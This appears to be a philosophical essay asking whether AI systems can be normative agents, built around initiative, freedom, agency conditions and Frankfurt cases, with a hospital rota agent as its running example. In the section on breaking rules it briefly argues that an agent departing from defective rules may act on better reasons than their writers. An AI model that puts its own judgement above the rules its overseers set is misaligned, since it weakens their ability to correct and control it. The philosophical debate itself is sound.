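# Proactivity and freedom as conditions for normative agency in artificial systems

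## What is a normative agent?

A norm is a standard by which conduct can be correct or incorrect, permitted or forbidden. Speed limits, the rules of chess and the duty to keep a promise are all norms. A normative agent is an agent that norms bind or guide, not merely a thing whose output others judge by norms. Adult humans are the standard example. Philosophers disagree about what else counts. Utrecht University's *Understanding agency, normativity and reasoning* lists among the open questions whether animals, plants or machines have agency, and whether agency depends on a metaphysical notion of free will.

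Some philosophers hold that a normative agent must act on its own initiative and act freely, and they would use these two conditions to decide whether machines qualify. AI systems get their goals from the people who build and run them, so they seem to fail both conditions. The strength of this reasoning depends heavily on what "bind or guide" means, and people use those words in rather different ways.

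### Three relations to a norm

A thermometer that shows 22°C in a room at 19°C gives an incorrect reading. People judge the reading by a standard, but the thermometer does nothing with that standard. It is merely *evaluable*, which is the weakest relation a thing can have to a norm and one that nearly everything people make or use has. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) also uses a thermometer as an example, and describes one with a wrong reading as "not mistaken but malfunctioning".

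A pharmacist looks up the maximum dose of a drug before she fills a prescription, finds the prescribed dose too high and rings the doctor. She is *norm-guided*: she acts as she does because a norm, the dose limit, requires it, and she can detect and correct her own breaches. The ability to correct matters because compliance alone is little evidence that a norm guides an agent. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, distinguishes conformance to a norm from commitment to it. A committed agent deserves praise if it complies and is, at first sight, open to blame if it violates the norm. A system without commitment merely conforms if it complies and is just incompetent if it violates the norm. So a normative agent can make mistakes, provided that it can recognize them and respond.

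Planning is not enough for guidance either. Silverstein's *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* distinguishes the capacity to deliberate and act on the result from the capacity to respond to reasons as reasons. Many theorists think the two are closely connected, but the connection needs an argument.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, uses a courtroom example to distinguish evaluation from guidance. A recording and a witness may both produce the true sentence "The defendant was at the scene". A court can only check the recording for accuracy, whereas the witness has obligations of testimony that she can keep or break. Sarma treats the difference as all or nothing. A system without the machinery to hold a norm as a boundary, and to stop before crossing it, is an instrument, however sophisticated. Fleig-Goldstein, by contrast, allows commitments to vary in strength.

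Sarma reserves the word "governed" for things like the witness, but the philosopher Tyler Burge uses it more broadly. A blog post, *Burge's Alternative to M-rationalism* (2010), reports his slogan that "norms need not guide" and gives the example of a monkey whose inference fits the principle of transitivity (if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C), although the monkey lacks the concept. For Burge, the principle governs that inference. In the vocabulary above, the inference is evaluable but the monkey is not norm-guided, since no recognition of the rule explains what it does.

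The strongest relation is being *answerable*, and it appears when things go wrong. Suppose the pharmacist skips the check and a patient falls ill. People may ask her why, expect a justification and blame her if she has none. When a thermostat malfunctions, by contrast, the fitting response is to repair it, as Fleig-Goldstein notes. Keshet similarly distinguishes deliberate deception, for which a person can be blamed, from harm caused during an epileptic seizure, for which they typically cannot.

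The dose limit did not guide the pharmacist on the day she skipped the check, and she is answerable anyway. What answerability needs is the capacity for guidance, whether or not the person uses it on the occasion. The reverse case is a small child who remembers halfway across the carpet that shoes come off at the door, and goes back. She follows a rule and corrects a breach, yet few people would hold her to account as they would an adult. (Philosophers often divide responsibility further. The entry on free will in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates answerability, attributability and accountability, the last of which concerns deserved praise and blame. "Answerable" covers both justification and blame in what follows.)

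### The hospital rota

A hospital asks a software agent to fill shifts at the lowest cost, under the rule that nobody works more than 48 hours a week. The agent can read staff records, message nurses and book temporary staff.

Its rota can be evaluated as soon as it exists. Anyone can add up the hours, and if one nurse has 52 in the second week, the rota breaks the rule. This would be equally true if someone had drawn up the rota by throwing dice.

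Guidance is harder to establish, and the hours alone will not reveal it. Suppose that one eight-hour shift is still empty. A permanent nurse who already has 44 hours that week would cost £300 for the shift, and a temporary nurse would cost £900. Suppose also that the programmers wrote the 48-hour rule into the software as a price of £200 for every hour over the limit. The permanent nurse then comes to

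$$300 + 4 \times 200 = 1100,$$

so the agent books the temporary one, and the rota complies. With a price of £100 an hour the permanent nurse comes to £700, and the breach goes through. The software keeps the rule only where keeping it is cheap.

People also break rules when enough is at stake, so weighing a rule against other things does not by itself show that the rule fails to guide. But when the rule is encoded as a penalty, the penalty alone determines how much the rule counts, and the software cannot assess whether the penalty adequately reflects the rule. For the rule to guide the agent, the agent would have to reject the 52-hour week because the rule forbids it. It would also have to notice, say, that a swap it approved on Thursday had pushed someone over the limit, and correct that without being told. Sarma holds that even an infinite penalty would not be enough, because it would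 still operate by maximisation. Programmers could instead have the software exclude every rota with a week above 48 hours before it compares the rest. It is open to dispute whether the rule would then guide the software or only constrain it.

The agent would be answerable only if the nurse with the 52-hour week were right to complain to the agent itself, demand a justification from it and resent a poor one. As things are, she would go to the ward manager, the hospital or the software supplier. Keshet argues that responsibility for systems built on language models stays with such people and institutions.

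### Initiative, freedom and goals

Proactivity means acting on one's own initiative and not only in response to a prompt or stimulus. In computer science, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, listed it with autonomy, social ability and reactivity as the four properties of what they called a weak notion of agency. A proactive agent, in their account, shows goal-directed behaviour by "taking the initiative". They imagined a digital assistant that learns that a conference has accepted a paper and begins to look into travel without being asked.

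*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) narrows the definition, counting behaviour as proactive only if no operative instruction prompted it. In the paper's example, an assistant overhears a colleague ask its user for a revised report by Friday, and the user agrees. Nobody has addressed the assistant, so anything it does next is based on its own appraisal. By this test, the rota agent would be proactive if it saw sick leave rising and drew up a reserve list that no instruction covered. Messaging nurses to fill shifts is not proactive, however many it messages, because the agent is still carrying out an instruction. Wooldridge and Jennings's wording would probably count the messages as proactive too.

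Philosophers sometimes require interactional asymmetry, which means that the agent, not its surroundings, regulates their interaction. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists it as one of three conditions in an account of minimal agency, the least demanding set of properties that makes something an agent.

"Freedom" is the more slippery term, and the argument about machines draws on three senses of it.

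The first sense of freedom is the absence of outside control. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry quotes Thomas Hobbes, who defined liberty as "the absence of all the impediments to action" that do not lie in the agent's own nature. A rota agent that makes bookings overnight without anyone's approval has a good deal of freedom in this sense.

The second is the ability to do otherwise, which Timpe (2018) calls the leeway conception in *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will*. On an old conditional analysis, an agent could have done otherwise if and only if it would have done otherwise had it chosen to. This analysis is compatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Critics object that it accounts for free action but not free will, because it doesn't address whether the agent could have *chosen* otherwise.

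The third sense is the power to determine one's own ends. It is close to what Timpe calls sourcehood, on which I choose freely only if I am the source of my choice. On the strict version Timpe sets out, my choice must not ultimately derive from anything outside me. Applied to ends, this means that a free agent must be the source of its own purposes. The best-known form of the idea is Kantian self-legislation, on which a free agent gives itself the law it acts on. An agent can easily be free in one sense and much less so in another, as when a prisoner who has worked out for herself what to live for has freedom in the third sense but very little in the first.

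An agent's ends, or goals, can be final or instrumental. It pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to another goal. The rota agent's final goal is to fill the rota at the lowest cost, and one of its instrumental goals is to ask a nurse to swap her Tuesday shift. Whether a goal is final depends on whose goal it is, since for the hospital the cheap rota is a means to caring for patients. *Goal choice* means adopting, rejecting or revising one's own final goals, so a system can be very inventive about means and still have no goal choice.

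According to Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), people mostly set the goals of current AI agents, while the agents have latitude over sub-goals and plans. For example, a passenger gives a driverless car its destination and the car works out how to get there. Chai and Railton add that the general idea of agency doesn't require this arrangement, since humans and other natural agents also form and modify their end goals.

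### The argument from assigned goals

The case against artificial normative agents can now take a definite form:

1. A normative agent must be the source of its own activity.
2. A normative agent must be free.
3. A system whose goals all come from others is neither the source of its own activity nor free.
4. Therefore such a system is not a normative agent.

The argument is valid. It is also stronger than it needs to be, because the lack of either proactivity or freedom would be enough for the conclusion, so an opponent has to rebut both points. To apply to any real AI system, the argument also needs the factual claim that the system has only assigned goals.

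Several recent works come close to this view. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current systems have genuine agency or autonomy, partly because these systems operate within rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributes to philosophers the view that AI systems will lack agency until they can deliberate about and evaluate goals they have set for themselves. Keshet reaches a similar verdict by a different argument. For Keshet, responsibility requires commitments, which in turn require states that mean something to the system itself and a capacity to take one's actions as one's own. Keshet holds that this kind of agency is already the freedom that matters. The argument does not depend on where the system's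 goals come from.

If "normative agent" meant only "thing that can be evaluated", the first two premises would be plainly false, because the thermometer does not initiate or choose anything, and its reading is still wrong. The argument would then fail even if the third premise were true.

The premises seem most plausible when they are about answerability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, resentment and censure seem unfair unless a person's actions were up to her, which is a strong reason to accept premise 2. It is not decisive, because some philosophers deny that responsibility needs free will, and those who accept the link disagree about which sense of freedom it involves. A nurse who falsifies a record on her manager's orders did not initiate the act, yet people rightly blame her. So "source" in premise 1 has to mean something like the author of the act, not the person who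 made the first move. On that reading, premise 1 is very close to the third sense of freedom, and the two conditions may be one. A defender of premise 3 has to explain why the nurse is answerable when her employer sets her goals at work. The natural reply is that she took the job, could leave it, and has other final goals of her own, which means that the premise depends mostly on the word "all".

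None of this automatically applies to guidance, because a system can be guided by norms without being answerable, as the example of the child on the carpet suggests. Someone who accepts the first two premises with blame in mind therefore need not conclude that no rule could ever guide the rota agent. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* similarly says that one can regard artificial agents as intentional agents without attributing moral responsibility to them.

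If the relation in question is guidance, premise 1 is doubtful as it stands. The pharmacist looked up the dose because she received a prescription, and the limit still guided her. The narrower claim that she must do the checking and correcting herself, rather than have a supervisor do it, is more plausible. Premise 2 must also be narrowed. If a locked cabinet physically prevented her from dispensing too much, the lock would explain the lawful dose. Some ability to do otherwise therefore seems necessary, though perhaps only in the conditional sense, but the case doesn't require that she be able to set her own ends.

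The deepest disagreement is over premise 3. The rota agent's goal and its 48-hour rule both come from the hospital, but the pharmacist did not write the dose limit either, and most of the norms that guide people come from outside them. A reply can be based on *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on a tradition in which standards arise from an agent's need to maintain its own organisation. A system trained on human-provided labels has no such need behind its standards. Its outputs are correct if they match the labels, and it neither evaluates itself nor has its own standards of success. A defender of the premise can say the same of the rota agent, since a 52-hour week is a failure for the nurse and the hospital but not for the software. On this view, the pharmacist differs because the dose limit is connected to things she already cares about, such as the patient and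 her licence.

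## Must a normative agent start its own activity?

Premise 1 of the argument from assigned goals requires a normative agent to be the source of its own activity. This could mean that the agent starts the activity, or that it controls how the activity goes, whoever or whatever started it. An agent quite often does one without the other, and the requirement to start the activity is much harder to defend.

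### Initiative in the service of someone else's goal

The travel assistant that Wooldridge and Jennings imagined takes the initiative in response to the email about the accepted conference paper. When they write that it acts "without prompting", they can only mean that nobody requested the search. Their agents must also be reactive, which means responding promptly to changes around them, so an outside event can trigger a proactive agent without making it any less proactive.

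The initiative also need not serve the agent's own goals. The assistant looks for flights because its user wants to attend the conference. Wooldridge and Jennings also mention benevolence, the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and always try to do what others ask. Their definitions allow an agent to be both benevolent and proactive. If proactivity requires only this, premise 3 is wrong about it, because a system could take initiative even if all its goals came from other people.

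A defender of the argument therefore needs a more demanding idea of a source, such as the one Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) offer in *Defining Agency*. Their subject is agency in general, from single cells upwards, and they say nothing about blame, but their account, if correct, also applies to normative agents. They complain that most definitions rely on undefined terms such as "action" and "goal", and they start from a description they expect few people to dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a specific environment. From this they derive three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

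Individuality means that the system itself, not an observer, determines where it ends and its environment begins. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent's boundary depended on an observer, that observer would need another observer to define its own boundary, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it keeps producing its own parts, including its membrane. In the authors' view, a robot's unity usually comes from its mechanical structure or from a designer's idea of what belongs together.

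### The gliding bird and the diver

Interactional asymmetry is the condition closest to premise 1. A system and its environment always affect each other, so it isn't obvious in what sense either could be the source of their interaction.

Some theorists use energy to decide whether a system starts its own activity. On this view, a cell acts when it spends energy to pump ions away from where physics alone would take them, but not when it bursts because water seeps in. Barandiaran and colleagues object that a gliding bird gets most of its push from the wind and contributes only slight wing movements, yet seems to be doing something when it glides towards a target. One can reply that the slight movements cause the flight, but that claim is no longer about what supplies the energy.

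A statistical measure of influence might do better. It would treat the system as the source if changes inside it come before changes outside it and help to predict them. The paper notes that such measures often assume stable statistics and only weakly nonlinear interactions, which may not hold in most cases. It also gives a counterexample in which one person falls off a cliff and another dives off it into the sea. Only the dive is an action, but gravity and air resistance dominate both descents apart from a split second at the edge, so a statistical measure would probably miss the difference without a large sample of nearly identical jumps and falls.

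Their solution is to ask for something weaker than causation, which they call modulation. Let *S* be the state of the agent, *E* the state of the environment, and *Q* the conditions and constraints under which the two interact:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E).$$

These equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. The asymmetry enters with a further equation,

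$$\Delta p = H_T(S), \qquad p \in Q,$$

where *p* stands for some of the conditions in *Q*, and *T* is a limited interval of time. For the diver, *p* includes her contact with the rock. Her leg muscles contract, which is a change in *S*. The contact ends, which is a change in *p*, and from then on she is in free fall. The person who slips also loses contact with the rock, but not through a coordinated change of this kind in their own state. The rest of *Q* matters too, because on level ground the diver's movement would produce only a small hop.

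An agent only needs to be able to modulate its interactions at certain times, and in the extreme case all it can do is halt an interaction. This is useful for thinking about norms, because an agent can often comply with a prohibition just by stopping.

The equations hardly constrain who starts the activity. The change in *p* depends on *S*, but *S* itself depends on *E*. If a shout from the water made the diver jump, the jump still satisfies the definition, because her state changed the terms on which she and the environment interacted.

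Modulation alone is a rather easy condition to meet, though. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller can often choose what to treat as a parameter and what to treat as an ordinary variable. For example, a thermostat modulates the exchange of heat with the room if the modeller treats the heater's on/off setting as a parameter, but this asymmetry disappears if the modeller treats the setting as another variable. Barandiaran and colleagues suspect that a better account would have to connect asymmetry with norms.

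They have a second reason to bring in norms. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body and change how she interacts with the cup she is holding, but they are not her actions, because there is no standard by which they could succeed or fail for her. When a system modulates an interaction to satisfy a norm, they call this regulation, and they hold that a system must regulate its interactions to be an agent. An agent can therefore fail by its own standard, unlike a planet, which cannot fail to obey the law of gravitation. They use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for simple cases like these.

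Having a norm of one's own is not sufficient for agency either. When a cat pulls her kitten close on a cold night, the kitten's body determines how warm it needs to be, and the interaction meets that need, but the mother regulates the interaction. A patient undergoing surgery is in the same position. Barandiaran and colleagues sort their main examples as follows.

| Case | Individual? | Active source of the interaction? | Norm from the system itself? | Agent? |
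|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A bacterium on a sugar gradient

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that leave it facing in a roughly random direction. It tumbles when its flagella, the filaments that propel it, reverse their rotation. If the sugar concentration has been rising, it tumbles less often, so runs towards the sugar last longer.

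Suppose the bacterium swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second and makes equal numbers of runs up and down the sugar gradient. If runs up last two seconds and runs down last one, each pair takes it 40 micrometres forwards and 20 back. On average, it gets 20 micrometres closer to the sugar every three seconds, although half its runs go the wrong way and it never steers. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium has no access to its own position in space. It encounters only a sugar concentration that rises and falls.

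The bacterium satisfies individuality because its metabolism keeps rebuilding the cell. It satisfies asymmetry because its internal state sets how often it tumbles, which changes how it interacts with the sugar. It satisfies normativity because the metabolism that keeps it in existence would stop without enough sugar.

Yet the bacterium hardly starts anything. It was already swimming when it came across the sugar, and its behaviour changes because the sugar concentration does. So the paper's clearest example of an active source is a system that responds to a stimulus.

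Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, made the idea of a norm more precise using a computer model of a minimal metabolism joined to a mechanism for climbing gradients. The simulated metabolism is viable under some conditions but in a precarious region under others, where it tends to die unless the environment changes. They define the "normative field" as the change in conditions that would bring it back to the viable region, and they count behaviour as norm-following if its effects correlate positively with that field. For example, a starving cell that needs more sugar follows the norm when it moves up the sugar gradient.

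But correlation is a weak test of guidance. *The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which a capacity to discriminate and respond to differences of value must guide the behaviour in the present. This matters for bacteria whose sensors respond to a chemical regardless of its effect on their metabolism, because they could move towards a substance they cannot digest. The last row of the table describes a bacterium whose response does depend on its metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues add in a footnote that a subsystem with a fixed norm, insensitive to the state of the whole, acts as an external constraint. They leave open how to classify reflexes.

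Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo object to the whole approach, arguing that attributing normativity to agents with no social life is deeply paradoxical and that dispositions can explain some living processes better. A cell is disposed to tumble less when sugar is rising, much as salt is disposed to dissolve. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still maintains that understanding purposive systems, from protocells to humans, requires the concepts of norms, purposes and reasons.

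The objection has some force if the question is whether the cell is guided by norms in the way the pharmacist is. The cell corrects its course, but there is no reason to think it does so because a norm requires it. This matters less for premise 1, which only requires that asymmetry be necessary for normative agency. Asymmetry could be necessary even if a bacterium has it too.

### Do asymmetry and norms define each other?

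The asymmetry and normativity conditions seem to presuppose each other if asymmetry needs norms to separate actions from tremors and norms apply only to what an agent does. Barandiaran and colleagues say their definition isn't circular, because none of its terms presupposes agency.

The full definition of an agent has two parts. First, an agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down in isolation. Second, it modulates its interaction with the environment adaptively, meaning that the changes help maintain some of those processes. Norms come from the network alone, since whatever would make it fall apart is bad for it. For example, one can say how warm a kitten has to be without mentioning anything it does. Asymmetry, in the strong sense that excludes tremors, needs both parts, so it depends on norms but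 not the reverse.

The normativity condition looks circular because it is worded in two ways. The abstract requires the agent to *regulate its activity* by norms, which already presupposes activity of its own. Under that wording, the kitten should fail on normativity as well as on asymmetry, and the conditions would be hard to tell apart. The table requires only that the norm come from the system, which avoids the circle and is why the kitten passes on normativity there.

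A causal loop remains. The bacterium swims towards sugar, the sugar feeds its metabolism, and its metabolism powers the swimming. This loop is not a problem for the definition, just as the mutual dependence of the heart and lungs is not a problem for anatomy.

Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, examined how the two conditions interact, then applied the definition to a simulated robot. A medium connects the robot's sensors to its motors so that patterns of movement it has followed before become more likely to recur. As a result, some patterns sustain themselves, rather like habits. Egbert argues that certain structures in the simulation qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that benefit their own viability. This supports the one-way reading, because we can identify the individual and what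 it needs to persist before asking whether its adjustments help. But the candidate for agency here is a pattern of activity, not the robot, and what is good for the pattern is far from a duty. If the pattern consisted of driving in circles, whatever kept the circling going would be good for it, even if it drained the robot's battery.

*I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) also uses the tremor case to connect asymmetry and norms, and holds that a genuine action should realise a value of the agent's own and lead to its self-maintenance. If self-maintenance means bodily survival, this cannot be right for normative agents, because a doctor who treats infectious patients may risk her life by doing what she ought to do. Barandiaran and colleagues allow a wider range of norms, including those of habits and of psychological and cultural life. On their account, an individual can also internalise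 social norms, so that failure affects, for example, her socially constructed identity.

### Duties that nobody asks one to perform

Perhaps the best reason to require initiative has nothing to do with biology. A swimmer sees a child go under at the far end of a pool. Nobody has asked her to do anything, and the child can't ask. She still has a duty to help, or at least to shout for someone who can. This suggests an argument:

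1. Some norms require an agent to act although nobody has requested it.
2. An agent that can act only on request cannot follow those norms.
3. Therefore an agent that follows them must be able to act without a request.

The argument is convincing within its limited scope. An agent can obey a prohibition on drowning people by sitting still, but it must act to fulfil a duty to rescue or warn.

However, a rescue that nobody requested still has a stimulus, the sight of the child. A good rescuer responds fast, so the duty requires reactivity at least as much as initiative. Some duties require more foresight. Whoever runs the pool should check the rescue equipment before anything has happened, though even then a date in a calendar may prompt the check. A positive duty can also be covered by an instruction, as when a lifeguard's contract requires her to rescue swimmers. *When Intelligence Becomes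 Agency* counts behaviour as proactive only if no operative instruction prompted it, so by that test her rescues might not be proactive.

The conclusion also applies only to agents who have such duties. A court interpreter speaks when somebody else has spoken and ideally volunteers nothing, but norms of accuracy and confidentiality still guide her. A person who couldn't act without a request would have an excuse for not rescuing the child, just as someone who can't swim has an excuse for not jumping in. She could still have a duty to answer questions truthfully.

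Even the interpreter has to correct her own mistakes unasked. If she realises that she has translated "the fourth" as "the fifth", she must say so without waiting for a request, since nobody else may know about the mistake. Norm-guided agents can, by definition, detect and correct their own breaches, so guidance requires some initiative. This initiative is modest, because the interpreter is responding to her own error, in a task already under way, and following the court's norm. A system that could correct only the errors its users pointed out would lack even this modest initiative.

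### The timer and the on-call doctor

A heating timer switches on the boiler at six every morning without anyone prompting it that day, but it is not an agent. A defender of the first-move requirement may fairly reply that whoever set the timer prompted it. That reply doesn't apply to a lamp that is wired to a Geiger counter and lights up when an atom in a speck of radioactive material decays. Nobody chose the moment, and on the usual understanding of the physics, no earlier event fixed it. It is hard to think of a more spontaneous start, yet the lamp is no closer to being an agent than the timer is.

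The same can happen in people. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The movement began with his own desire, but it was not something he did, on purpose or otherwise. Philosophers call cases like this deviant causal chains. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, thinks they are a good reason to stop trying to rescue causal theories of action, and proposes to start instead from the intuition that control identifies agency.

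Prichard's *Acting, Willing, Desiring* attributes an older, opposing view to the philosopher John Cook Wilson, that to act is to originate something. The climber isn't a counterexample to this view if "originate" means more than "cause from within". But anyone who defends the view this way has to explain what more it means, and control is the obvious answer.

So starting one's own activity isn't sufficient for normative agency, and the example of an on-call doctor suggests that it isn't necessary either. She is asleep at home when the hospital rings. She drives in because of the call, examines the patient because a nurse asks her to, and writes a prescription because the patient needs one. Other people or events start each of these actions. She is still subject to all the norms of her profession, and if the nurse suggests a dose above the limit, she refuses. If she prescribed carelessly,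 people would blame her, and the fact that she came only because she was called would not excuse her.

One can object that she took the job herself and starts plenty of things on her days off, so the example shows only that she need not use her initiative on this occasion, and she might still need to have it. But an illness could leave her unable to begin anything until somebody speaks to her, yet able to reason as well as before once someone does. She would still check the dose, refuse improper requests and correct her own slips before handing over the chart. People would excuse her for failing to warn a stranger in the street, but they would have no reason to excuse a careless prescription. She would have fewer duties than before, but she would still be a normative agent.

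Carter discusses an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which the agent starts even less. A driver coasts downhill under gravity alone. He is content with his speed and direction, so he does nothing, but he is ready to brake or steer if that changes. Frankfurt holds that the driver is guiding the movement. He calls behaviour purposive when its course would be adjusted to compensate for interference, but he counts it as action only if the agent guides those adjustments. The widening of a pupil as the light fades is purposive, but the person doesn't guide it. The driver resembles the gliding bird, and the pupil resembles the fixed subsystem that Barandiaran and colleagues treat as an external constraint.

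In *Adaptivity*, Barandiaran and Moreno (2008) discuss a remote-controlled robot that compensates for disturbances only because its operator makes it do so. They conclude that the adaptivity belongs to the operator, not the robot. A doctor called in by a hospital also acts on an outside signal, but the call only gets her started. She then decides what to do and whether to stop, whereas the operator's signals determine each of the robot's adjustments. This difference would remain even if the robot happened to move first and the doctor never did.

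Premise 1 should therefore say that a normative agent must itself adjust what it does to the norm, however its activity began. This includes stopping when the norm forbids going on and correcting its own breaches without being asked. Agents with duties to warn or rescue must also be able to act without a request.

This makes the argument from assigned goals harder to defend. What matters is whether the rota agent itself holds its bookings to the 48-hour rule. A manager's click starts the agent, and the hospital gave it the goal of a cheap rota, but neither fact settles that question. To restore the argument, a defender would have to add that the norm or the goal must be the agent's own. Barandiaran and Moreno do add this. They argue that a thermostat or a target-seeking missile corrects its behaviour but has no purpose of its own, because designers defined the state it aims at. But this requirement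 concerns where goals come from, and an agent could still fail it no matter how often it took the initiative.

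## Must a normative agent be free?

According to premise 2 of the argument from assigned goals, a normative agent must be free. Supporters of the premise can argue that a norm binds only those who could break it, that people have obligations only if they have alternatives, or that norms exist only for a being that can step back from its impulses and decide what to do about them. These arguments rely on different senses of freedom, and they do not all concern the same relation to a norm.

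### The possibility of breaking a rule

In *The Error Condition*, Fix introduces the condition that a principle is a norm for someone's action only if that person can err with respect to it. He contrasts norms with laws of nature. If a fruit falls faster than a supposed law of gravity allows, the supposed law is false, but if an American driver keeps to the left, the driver is in the wrong and the traffic law is still valid. Fix quotes the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who writes that "there is no normativity if you cannot go wrong". The condition seems to lead easily to freedom in the sense of an ability to do otherwise, since an agent that can both keep and break a norm has two courses open to it.

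Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, takes that step for moral norms. He imagines MU14, a service robot with a built-in taser at a military facility, where a drunk and bad-tempered colleague, Frank, is blocking a doorway. The robot forms the beliefs that (A) tasering Frank would clear the doorway, (B) it would be morally wrong to taser him in these circumstances, and (C) it is good to accept B as a valid verdict on A. Podschwadek calls forming belief C normative endorsement, and he thinks that praise depends on it. If the robot spared Frank only because it feared that its owners would dismantle it, it would behave correctly but deserve no praise.

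Podschwadek argues that if a robot can endorse a moral rule by reasoning about it, it can also reason its way to rejecting the rule. It might well do so, because moral rules are incomplete and not very consistent, and a capable reasoner would notice. The robot might then improve the rules or improvise, but it might also stop treating them as reasons at all. Its makers could prevent this by hard-wiring the rules, but then the robot would be good only in the sense that a sharp knife is good. The ability to accept or reject rules by reasoning is compatible with determinism, since the reasoning may itself be determined. It is also compatible with acting mostly from habit, as people do, provided that the agent could review its rules.

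Podschwadek moves too quickly from endorsing a rule to being able to reject it. Someone checking a valid proof may be too competent to find fault with it, but her acceptance still rests on her own judgement because she would have rejected the proof if it had contained a mistake. Similarly, MU14 endorses the rule about tasers if it would have refused a bad rule, and it does not also need to be able to refuse a good one. Refusing a rule is also not always wrong. The defects Podschwadek describes are real, so an agent that departs from a defective rule may be acting on better moral reasons than the people who wrote it. His argument supports requiring an ability to revise rules in response to reasons, but not an ability to choose wrongdoing.

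Fix, building on work by Douglas Lavin, objects more generally to the idea that an agent must have the power to break a norm, arguing that it would leave no norms at all. If people had one capacity to comply with norms and another to deviate from them, they would need to know which one to use. Any answer would be another norm that they could comply with or deviate from, so they would never get beyond "do this or don't", an instruction that nobody could break. If the capacity to act were instead a single capacity both to comply and to deviate, exercising it properly would require doing both at once, and nobody could obey an instruction to do that.

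Fix avoids the problem by treating error as something that can happen while an agent is doing something else. Only a creature that can walk can trip, but tripping is not a separate skill. Gilbert Ryle, whom Fix quotes, made the same point about a speller's tendency to misspell, which he called "not another competence but a liability". A pharmacist who reads 0.5 milligrams as 5 breaks the dose limit without choosing to. Because she can make this kind of mistake, the limit is a norm for her, even if she could never deliberately poison a patient.

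Fix holds that even a perfectly rational human being can err, because the world can always interfere. An expert builder of sandcastles may do everything right and still lose the castle to a freak wave. This is plausible for norms about results, but some norms concern only what a person intends, and it is hard to see how outside interference could make a kind person intend harm. If she has become so kind that she can no longer intend it, Fix's condition seems to imply that the norm against intending harm no longer applies to her. But people don't escape a norm by becoming very good at keeping it. Lavin prefers a weaker condition, that some possible agent could break the norm. This avoids the odd result and requires no freedom of the agent to whom the norm applies.

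A thermometer can give a wrong reading, so the possibility of error doesn't distinguish free agents from instruments, although it does distinguish norms from laws of nature. (Fix would not count the thermometer, because he attributes capacities only to organisms, but that restriction has nothing to do with freedom.) The violation argument therefore fails to support premise 2 if it is about evaluation. Guidance adds an ability to detect and correct breaches, which an agent can exercise on its slips. Podschwadek's claim about praise remains, and it concerns answerability. It rests on his assumption that a praiseworthy agent could have acted differently, which needs its own defence.

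### Obligation and alternatives

The assumption follows from the view that people are morally responsible for what they do only if they could have done something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes this as a standard view through most of the history of philosophy. Everyday excuses support it. If Kurt steals John's lunch because a bully forces him to, or because someone has brainwashed him, it no longer seems right to blame Kurt. But people in such cases may also lack other important capacities, and this may be what excuses them. Adding that it is unfair to blame people for what they couldn't avoid doesn't help much, because anyone who doubts that responsibility requires alternatives will also doubt that fair blame requires them.

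A less circular argument starts from the principle that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers often associate with Kant. No individual has a duty to end world hunger, because no individual can do it. Applied to wrongdoing, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for an act only if she ought not to have done it.
2. If she ought not to have done it, she could have refrained.
3. Therefore she deserves blame only if she could have refrained.

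The argument covers only wrong actions. When somebody does what she ought to do, the principle that "ought" implies "can" requires only that she could do it, and her doing it proves that she could. It doesn't require that she could have done anything else. To derive alternatives from every obligation, one would have to add that "ought" implies "could fail to", and an agent can meet that condition just by being liable to slips, as with the pharmacist's misreading.

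Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against the conclusion. In his first example, Jones has already decided to do something when another person threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear, he is not responsible. But suppose that Jones would have given in to the threat, yet in fact acts only on his earlier decision. Frankfurt judges him just as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. One can object that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the example so that Jones could not have done otherwise.

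In the new version, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. He can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one of the two decisions. If Jones were about to decide against the action, Black would use a threat, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain to make him decide for it. Jones decides for it on his own, and Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but Black's readiness to intervene had no influence on him, so it would be odd to excuse him because of that readiness. Frankfurt concludes that an inability to do otherwise excuses a person only if he acted solely because of it.

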